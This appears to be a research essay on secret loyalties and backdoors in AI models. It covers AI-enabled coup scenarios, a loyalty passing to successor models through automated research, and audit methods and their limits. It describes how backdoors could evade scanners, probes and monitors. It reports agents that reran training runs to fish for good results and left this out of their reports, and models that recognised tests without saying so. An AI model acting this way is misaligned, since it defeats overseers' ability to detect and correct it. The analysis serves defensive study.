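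The AI also works quickly in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent after another two and a half hours. That was a fast response to a single agent. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the reviews would take almost two years, though a company would presumably hurry in an emergency.

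Even reversible harm can be ruinous when there is enough of it. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives poison a coding agent's training data so that it adds subtle security flaws only when it recognises American software, and rarely enough that they look like normal mistakes. Researchers find out nine months later. By then the agent has written nearly all new code and nobody can tell the safe parts from the rest, so companies and government have to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch. Any real organisation that kept no record of which code its agents had written would face the same problem. Some of the damage, such as the theft of military secrets, could not be undone at all.

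The natural response is to delegate only reversible decisions to AI and leave the rest to humans. This would help a great deal, and companies still do it for their most serious decisions. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not yet said which.

Reserving irreversible decisions for people is difficult in practice, however. A person who approves one often relies on an AI's summary of the options, and the experiment with secretly instructed agents suggests how much that can matter. A series of reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. An AI might get access to one more system, then recommend switching off a monitor because it causes delays, then help choose the next supplier. An official could have cancelled any of these steps, but by the end may depend on the AI for the information that would show why to cancel them.

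### How delegation could lead to a seizure of power

The most extreme loss would be control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this could happen in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy. Leaders have often been stopped when enough of these people refused. If AI does their jobs, whoever controls the AI no longer needs their consent.

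In one of the report's scenarios, the United States puts all its advanced AI development under a single project in 2030. The head of the project gradually replaces the researchers with AIs that obey only him. He has them build a secret loyalty to himself into every later system, including the ones that design the army's drones and tanks. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House and the generals cannot override them.

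Forethought argues that military buyers may test such equipment too late, though they would surely test it carefully. If the AIs that designed the equipment already have the secret loyalty, they can put great effort into making the equipment pass. And if one company is far ahead, it may be both the army's main supplier and the only organisation with the expertise to inspect its products.

A coup also wouldn't require every weapon to be loyal to the plotters. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in.

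Another of Forethought's scenarios doesn't require robots. Officers have come to rely on AI for strategic advice, and most of them use the same system because it is the best. A few senior officials hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer believes the others have accepted the coup, so nobody resists. A secret loyalty in the system would work just as well as a hack. This is like the earlier example of the five posts, except that people still hold them. The officers may all be honest, but they rely on the same source to learn what the others think.

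The adviser scenario seems more plausible in the near term because it requires officers to believe something false for perhaps a few hours, while the other requires an army to hand over much of its fighting strength to machines. Both assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy and hacking. Even so, officers could defeat the adviser by phoning one another.

The plotters in both scenarios are insiders, and an outsider would face an extra difficulty. A general or a president who takes over a government can expect many people to go on obeying it. A foreign state that seized the same robots would be an invader, opposed by the population and the country's allies. It would probably need to put a local politician in charge, and that politician might not know where the help had come from.

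A foreign state could gain a great deal from a secret loyalty without seizing power in another country. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an adversary might backdoor autonomous weapons so that they do not fire on anything carrying certain visual markers. This would help the adversary in a war if the other side had stopped checking its weapons.

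## How a loyalty could pass to later models

Delegation gives a hidden loyalty more influence, but the loyalty would normally end when the developer replaced the model. It might continue if that model helped build its replacement. Computer scientists have known about a simpler version of this problem for more than forty years.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into binary code, which computers run. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler that secretly plants a flaw in every later version of itself.

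The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so programmers make each new version by running its source code through the old one. Thompson exploited this in three steps:

1. He altered the compiler's source code so that the compiler would recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a password he knew, as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
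2. He added another alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the result.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

The source code was then clean, but every compiler built from it had the flaw, and so did every login program those compilers produced. Thompson gives a harmless example of the same effect. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. Somebody has to write 11 into the compiler's source once. After one compilation, the compiler's binary contains the number, so they can replace it with \v in the source, where 11 no longer appears.

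Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they did not entirely write themselves. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, he carried out the attack inside his organisation. Someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a small mistake in how the backdoor copied some text. While investigating, they rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code and accidentally removed the flaw.

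### The same loop in AI development

AI models now do much of the work of developing their successors, and many of these tasks would give a model with a secret loyalty a chance to influence the next model.

| Job | What a loyal model might do |
|---|---|
| Writing training data | Include examples that teach the loyalty |
| Filtering data | Let an attacker's documents through |
| Grading answers | Give slightly higher scores to answers that favour the principal |
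| Writing training code | Slip in a change that nobody approved |
| Testing the successor | Report that it found nothing |

Outsiders may not know which models helped to make others. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in post-training a smaller model, Luna, which it said saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card for these models does not mention Sol's role.

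The training data could also look clean, as Thompson's source code did. In experiments on subliminal learning, models have passed preferences to other models through text that never mentions those preferences.

But training copies far less exactly than a compiler does. Subliminal learning almost disappears when the two models are of different kinds, and later training weakens many backdoors. A loyalty could also change as it passed from model to model. Loyalty to a minister might become loyalty to the ministry, and then a general fondness for governments. Users might notice that fondness, as Thompson's colleagues noticed the extra bytes.

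If each generation passes the loyalty on correctly with probability r, the chance that it survives n generations is

rⁿ

For example, if each model has an 80% chance of passing the loyalty to its successor, the loyalty has a 33% chance of surviving five generations. Unlike Thompson's compiler, however, a capable model could test its successor and try again if the copy was bad. With two independent attempts per generation, the chance of passing the loyalty on rises to 96%, and the chance of it surviving five generations rises to 82%. These numbers are invented, and each extra attempt would leave more evidence for people to find. The model would also have to recognise a bad copy, which is hard for the same reason that attackers struggle to verify a standing loyalty.

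### Why automated research matters so much

Banerjee and Tom Davidson of Forethought both think a planted loyalty could first become catastrophic when AI research is automated, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to later models without the attacker's help.

The loyalty would pass to a more capable model with each generation. The original model would only need to be good at training models, even if it could not seize power itself.

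Banerjee adds that the attacker probably needs an automated researcher too. He expects planting a loyalty to be too difficult for one person without a lot of help from AI, so the natural approach is to get access to a company's internal AI researcher and have it do the work. Automation would therefore make an attack easier as well as more valuable. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation could also leave people very little time to study one generation of models before the next arrives.

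The threshold is probably less sharp than it sounds. A loyal model could pass on its loyalty without doing all of a company's research if it wrote most of the post-training data and nobody checked its work. But it might fail even in a largely automated company if people still chose the data and ran the tests.

### How far automation has gone

AI agents now write code and, on some projects, propose and test their own ideas, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

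*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

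Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

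A company that works twice as fast with AI still depends on its staff, and AI developers' own assessments do not report full automation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon also lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

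In mid-2026, AI agents still fell short of human researchers in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

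The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several poor results.

Kirgis and colleagues set a less structured task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments to work on each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

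The company Prime Intellect also found that none of its agents produced a fundamentally new training method, although some models chose and ran experiments much better than others. Newer models have since replaced all the ones behind these results, and two papers and one invention are a small sample.

The tests also reward original ideas, which a loyal model may not need, because it could pass on its loyalty using methods that researchers have already published. A model that would fail both tests might still manage to do so, although Fable 5.1's trouble with a known method suggests that success wouldn't be certain.

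### What a model would need to pass a loyalty on

To pass its loyalty on, a model needs an opportunity to affect its successor, the skill to plant the loyalty, the intent to do so, and a way to hide it from people. Researchers have seen parts of each.

| Requirement | Observed so far | Not yet shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Agents help to write the code and data for later models | An agent running a frontier model's whole training without people |
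| Skill | Agents do research engineering unaided, and human researchers have planted narrow loyalties | An agent planting a standing loyalty in another model |
| Intent | In artificial simulations, models tampered with code and records to influence later events | A model trying to pass on a loyalty that somebody planted |
| Concealment | Models with narrow loyalties passed audits, and agents left tricks out of their research reports | A loyal model hiding its work on a successor from people who were checking it |

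In Epoch AI's experiment, when the two models struggled to make progress, they reran almost identical training runs until chance made their methods look better. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that one set of reruns was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Neither model was serving a hidden principal, and Owen and Bye are not sure how far this was deliberate cheating. The researchers discovered the reruns because they checked every result and read the transcripts. A company that relied on the reports would have believed that both methods worked.

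Intent to pass on a loyalty has the least evidence behind it, and it depends heavily on the kind of loyalty. A model that only encourages extremists to help one politician has no reason to tamper with training data. A model whose goal is for the politician to gain power might treat a loyal successor as the best way to achieve that. An attacker could also make passing on the loyalty part of the goal, and Davidson's example of a hidden goal includes spreading the loyalty to other powerful AIs. A narrow loyalty could still pass on by accident if the model wrote enough of its successor's training data.

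### Whether people would notice

People might catch a model tampering with its successor, but they would have an enormous amount of material to read. Lermen imagines 10,000 automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens a second:

10⁴ × 10³ = 10⁷ tokens per second, or about 10¹² per day

A thousand full-time readers would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the total. If AI computing power keeps growing at its recent rate of about 3.3 times a year, that share will fall to about one millionth in four years.

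The estimate is rough, since agents spend some of their time waiting for experiments, and people can concentrate on the code and data that go into the next model instead of reading everything. But even that data can contain trillions of tokens, so AI has to do most of the checking, and the checker might be a copy of the model under suspicion. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few rounds of work turn out fine.

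Banerjee is more hopeful about catching the attack at the start. An attacker who uses an automated researcher has to tell it what to do, probably in fairly plain language, and a company can monitor what its staff ask its AIs to do much more easily than it can monitor everything the AIs do. But this protects only against the first planting. Thompson needed his altered source code for only one compilation. Similarly, an attacker whose model passes on its own loyalty might never have to send another message.

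### Whether rival companies' models would stay clean

A loyalty that passes from one of a company's models to the next does not necessarily spread to other companies' models. Banerjee expects loyalties to be uncorrelated between companies, because each exists only where somebody managed to plant it. A government that suspected one model could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and look for discrepancies in their answers. This comparison is less useful against accidental misalignment, which might affect every company's models for the same reasons.

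Models from different companies are only partly separate, because companies build products on one another's open models and train on text written by other models. A preference planted in such text has sometimes passed between different families of models, though unpredictably.

Automated research could also make rivals less useful as a check. If AI let one company improve its models twice as fast as its rivals, its lead would grow each year by a year of the rivals' progress. After a few years, the rivals' models might be too weak to check its work.

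### Wheeler's reply to Thompson

David A. Wheeler found a way to detect Thompson's attack and described it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains the method, which uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler supposedly came from compiling its own source code.

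1. Compile s with a different compiler, T, and call the result X. X and A are different files, because compilers translate in different ways, but X should behave as s describes.
2. Compile s again, this time with X, and call the result Y.

If A is faithful to its source, s, then Y and A will be bit-for-bit identical. If A contains a flaw that is missing from s, they will differ, unless T inserts the same flaw. The method requires the suspect compiler to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberately planted flaw.

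T doesn't have to be a good compiler, or even free of malicious code, as long as it doesn't interfere with this test. Defenders can also choose T after the attack, so the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defenders might use.

An AI company could try something similar by training a successor twice, using another company's model to write, filter and grade the data the second time. But the two successors would not be identical, because they would have learned from different data, so the company would have to compare their behaviour, where a hidden loyalty might not show. Any difference it found would prove little, because models without hidden loyalties also answer many questions differently. Training a frontier model twice also costs vastly more than compiling a program twice.

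Even an exact match would be less useful than it is for compilers. Wheeler notes that a compiler that passes his test may still be malicious. Passing only means that people can find out what it does by reading its source code. A company with complete records might repeat a training run and confirm that the recorded code and data produced the model. But nobody can read training data and work out everything a model will learn from it, and a model with a secret loyalty may have written some of that data.

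Wheeler's use of independent tools applies to AI training better than his test for identical files does. If one company's model writes training data and another's filters it, an attacker may have to corrupt both models, or find poisoned data that an uncorrupted filter misses.

A company could also build a successor without help from the suspect model or anything it had written, much as Thompson's colleagues did by accident. That would probably stop the loyalty from being passed on, provided the older tools and data were clean. But if AI was responsible for most of the company's recent acceleration, the company would have to give up much of that speed while its rivals kept theirs.

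## Finding a hidden loyalty

Auditors can look for a hidden loyalty in a model's behaviour, its training data, or its weights and internal activity. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its behaviour, while the developer can usually examine all three. In experiments, more access has not always made audits better.

### Swapping the principal

The simplest test for favouritism is to give a model the same request many times and change only who benefits. To test a travel assistant for loyalty to a hotel chain, an auditor could invent a hotel, describe it in detail, and ask whether a traveller should book it. In some conversations the hotel belongs to the suspected chain, and in others to a similar one. The auditor then calculates

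bias = P(recommends | suspected chain) − P(recommends | similar chains)

Only the name changes, so if the bias is too large to be chance, the name must be causing it. The bias could still be innocent, for example if the model has read that one chain has bedbugs. The comparison chains should therefore match the suspected one in price, size and reputation.

Small biases take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose the assistant recommends the hotel about half the time. With 200 answers for each name, chance alone would produce a gap of five percentage points or more about a third of the time. The auditor would need roughly 1,600 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point bias.

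Kwon and colleagues also recommend scenarios in which the suspected principal has something at stake, since a model loyal to a foreign ministry may show no bias in a scenario about hotels.

A model that recognises the test can defeat it by treating every name alike, and it may not say that it has recognised the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by changing the names in real customer requests. If each conversation starts with no memory of the others, the model also never sees two versions of the same request together.

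### AI auditors

Matched controls require the auditor to suspect somebody. An auditor with no suspect has to explore, which AI agents can do cheaply. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well agents do this on the models in AuditBench. These were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

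| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model's own guesses at what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Answers that the agent had started for the model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by the auditing program Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

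In the three best results, another AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

Tools for looking inside the model were less useful than the best prompting. The attempt to make models more honest caused some to falsely confess to misalignment, so the agent pursued false leads. Another tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It revealed features related to competitive programming in a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

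The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Average success on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker who knew this would presumably use the second kind of training.

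These figures probably overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because it knew that every model had something to find. They do not measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. But the agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time, and a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

### Searching the training data

Human auditors did well in an earlier experiment, a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. They identified it after finding the training data that had put it there. The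 paper also introduced the technique of getting a model to write the user's messages, which later did well in AuditBench.

The result suggests that skilled people can find a concealed objective with the right evidence. But it involved only one model, and the auditors had access to incriminating data that they could understand. An attacker who used data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, where the poison looked like concise answers to ordinary questions, would leave much less evidence in the data. Access to a model's behaviour alone may also be too little. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, such access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

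### Probes for sleeper agents

An auditor with the weights can also watch a model's internal activity while it works. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They used probes, as Sturgeon and colleagues later did to test personas. To build one, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of text and takes the difference between the average activity on each:

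d = average(h | first set) − average(h | second set)

The probe's score for a new prompt is d · h, where h is the list of numbers inside the model at some point in its processing. A high score means the model's activity resembles its activity on the first set.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes predicted a model's misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts contained nothing about the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt leading to bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

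A probe like this works only when the trigger is present, so it can help guard a model in use but does little for an auditor who cannot find the trigger. It may also fail on other kinds of models, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal activity look much like its activity on harmless requests. A probe for harmful requests might therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

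Developers now use probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, investigating agents and finally people.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know what its trigger would be, if it has one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models memorise the poisoned training examples unusually well and can be made to repeat them.

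1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings. Some outputs repeat poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It picks out the strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

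In the third step the scanner looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output differs from its usual answer, and the output becomes more predictable. Predictability has a standard measure, entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of every possible next token. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and falls to zero when the model is certain of one.

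The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that entirely different words could also set it off. But similar-looking triggers mostly failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a trigger more exact.

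Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a defence and lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a model they can reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

A hidden loyalty would be even harder to find. The final step used one check for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so someone would have to design a new check for loyal behaviour. A standing loyalty also has no trigger string to recover.

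Even a trigger based on a theme may be too vague for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short random outputs was related to the backdoor. That output, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner looks for strings that recur, so a single example would not have helped much.

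Qin and Hua looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the auditor already knew what bad action the model would take. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the bad action, then tried to interpret those changes to learn what normally caused them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor built to evade detection. Some methods detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A warning may be enough for a customer, who can choose another model, but a developer who has spent heavily on training will want to know what is wrong.

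### Reading a model's goals

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would ideally let an auditor see a loyalty directly by checking whether the model gives one actor special weight in its decisions. Kwon argues that a model with a standing loyalty must keep considering whether to act, so even if it decides to wait, the deliberation may leave traces. But every model has plenty of internal activity about famous politicians, so an auditor would have to distinguish loyalty to one of them from ordinary knowledge.

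Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recently built a tool that translates this activity into English. They trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the tool to discover that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, and the researchers then confirmed this by other methods. Agents with the tool also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data. However, training rewards accurate reconstructions rather than truthful descriptions, so a plausible description may be wrong.

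Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully explain how models work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating models' internal activity into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to base some of the monitors it uses on this method. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

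Lindsey also gives a reason for urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a model with a secret loyalty could do more of its planning in ways that only interpretability would reveal. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could become less effective.

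For now, interpretability can give an auditor good leads and sometimes strong evidence. It cannot provide a list of a model's goals.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Audits also have a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

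They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. For every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

| P(D flags the backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model) |

must be so small that it makes no practical difference. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist, under assumptions that depend on how much the tester can see.

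If the tester can only submit inputs and look at the results, the company can backdoor any model. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An application with a valid signature gets whatever decision the company wants. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree. Someone who can read the model's internals still couldn't find such an application, but might notice the signature check.

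The stronger result covers testers who can see all the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain simple networks, in which the training procedure picks the first layer of weights at random and never changes them. The company trains the model exactly as agreed, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, testers would have to solve problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that are hard enough to base cryptography on.

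The proofs leave several questions about language models open. Developers adjust all of a language model's weights during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive that. Their attacker also runs the training. An outsider who can only poison data has much less control, and the paper suggests that poisoning probably leaves detectable statistical traces. The proofs also concern a model that outputs yes or no on command. They do not show that anyone can hide a goal in a model, or that people would fail to notice the consequences once the model acted on it.

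The theorem shows that, if its cryptographic assumptions hold, no test of a finished model can rule out every possible backdoor when an untrusted company trained it.

### A short list of suspects

An auditor testing for loyalty to particular people has a fairly short list to check. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in rival and allied states and the leaders of AI companies. Adding everyone at those companies with access to training systems would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000.

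Suppose an auditor tests a model separately for loyalty to each of n people, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. A model with no secret loyalty will produce an average of 0.01n false alarms. If the tests are independent, it will pass all of them with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Names tested | Expected false alarms per clean model | Chance that a clean model passes every test |
|---|---|---|
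| 25 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 20 | Practically zero |

Even with 25 names, most alarms will be false if loyalties are rare. If one model in 100 is loyal to someone on the list and the test detects 80% of such loyalties, testing 100 models would produce about 25 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 true ones. A flagged name would have only about a 3% chance of being a real principal.

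The auditor can reduce false alarms by retesting the flagged names with new scenarios. If the second test also has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms among 25 names drops from 0.25 to 0.0025. But the errors may not be independent. A model might consistently speak well of a popular president because most of its training data does, and more tests of the same kind would confirm the bias but not its cause.

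The list also has to include the right name. A foreign state might make a model loyal to a local politician or a front company that no auditor would think to test. If a password triggers the loyalty, testing the right name may still reveal nothing unless the auditor also has the password.

### Posing as the principal

If a model obeys its principal more readily than it obeys anyone else, an auditor can pose as the principal and see whether the model becomes unusually obedient.

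In a crude version, the auditor claims to be each person on the list in turn and makes the same improper request. A careful attacker will have trained the model to ignore such claims, so the imitation has to be more convincing. The auditor could fine-tune a copy of the model on invented documents that make it believe its principal is now in charge, or edit its written reasoning to create the same belief.

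Auditors can also have a model write the users' messages and see what kind of user it produces. One behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent use this method, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from other companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The method did much less well against Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalties, so its success depends on how the loyalty got into the model.

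An attacker who can edit the weights might make impersonation impossible by having the model check messages for a digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a small neural network can check some kinds of signature, and an auditor who had seen old signed messages still could not forge a new one. A standing loyalty to a famous person with stable interests might not require any contact at all, in which case there would be nobody to impersonate.

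### What a clean audit establishes

A clean audit is evidence against the kinds of loyalty it could have found. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor that produces a fixed reply. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 such models. If that rate holds and the scanner never flags a clean model, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.12%. The scan barely changes the chance of a standing loyalty, because the scanner does not look for one.

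Audits could also miss a real attacker's planted loyalty more often than a researcher's, because an attacker can keep adjusting a model until it passes the published tests. Auditors therefore have reason to keep some tests private and to use methods that fail for different reasons. A loyalty that doesn't show in a model's conversations might show in its internal activity, or the other way round.

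An audit also covers only the version and setting that the auditors examined, not later training, new notes in an agent's memory or a system prompt edited the following week. An auditor can fairly conclude only that a particular version showed no sign of loyalty to certain people under certain tests. That may be enough to let the system recommend hotels, where mistakes do little harm, but it is weak evidence for trusting it with a power grid.

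### Removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger

If an audit finds something suspicious, the developer may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. Ordinary safety training is a poor way to do this. It failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, and training the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect.

A technique called targeted latent adversarial training does not require the trigger, because it disturbs the model's internal activity directly. Software searches for the disturbance δ that produces the worst behaviour, and training then adjusts the weights W so that the model behaves well anyway:

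minimise over W [ maximum over δ of L(h + δ, W) ]

where L is high when the model behaves badly. If a trigger works by pushing the model's activity in some direction, the search may find that direction without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the method improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers in the models tested.

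Another approach is to find and disable the parts of the model responsible for the loyalty, but it is easy to pick the wrong ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model into another language. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet disabling them rarely stopped the switch. Disabling some features in the main stream of information between layers did suppress it. A loyalty that affects many kinds of decisions may be harder to isolate than a change of language.

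Goldwasser and colleagues propose leaving the backdoor in place and disrupting the trigger. Their method adds random noise to each input and averages the model's results, so that a tiny change to a loan application no longer changes the decision. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. For a language model, the nearest equivalent might be to paraphrase every request before the model reads it. That could destroy a trigger made of an odd string of characters, but probably not one based on the meaning of a request.

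Nobody appears to have shown that any of these methods can remove a standing loyalty. It would also be hard to tell whether a method had worked. Researchers who plant a backdoor can try the trigger again after the repair, but a developer who never found the trigger can only observe that the model behaves well, as it did before the repair.

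## What would make delegation safer against outside corruption

No audit can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, so anyone who relies on a model also needs to know how its developer made it. Similarly, pharmacists cannot test every pill without using them all up, so they rely partly on the factory's records and on inspectors who visit it. AI companies are only beginning to keep records that could be used this way.

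### Three levels of company security

Tom Davidson of Forethought describes three levels of security, which he calls Plans C, B and A. Each adds one measure to the level before it.

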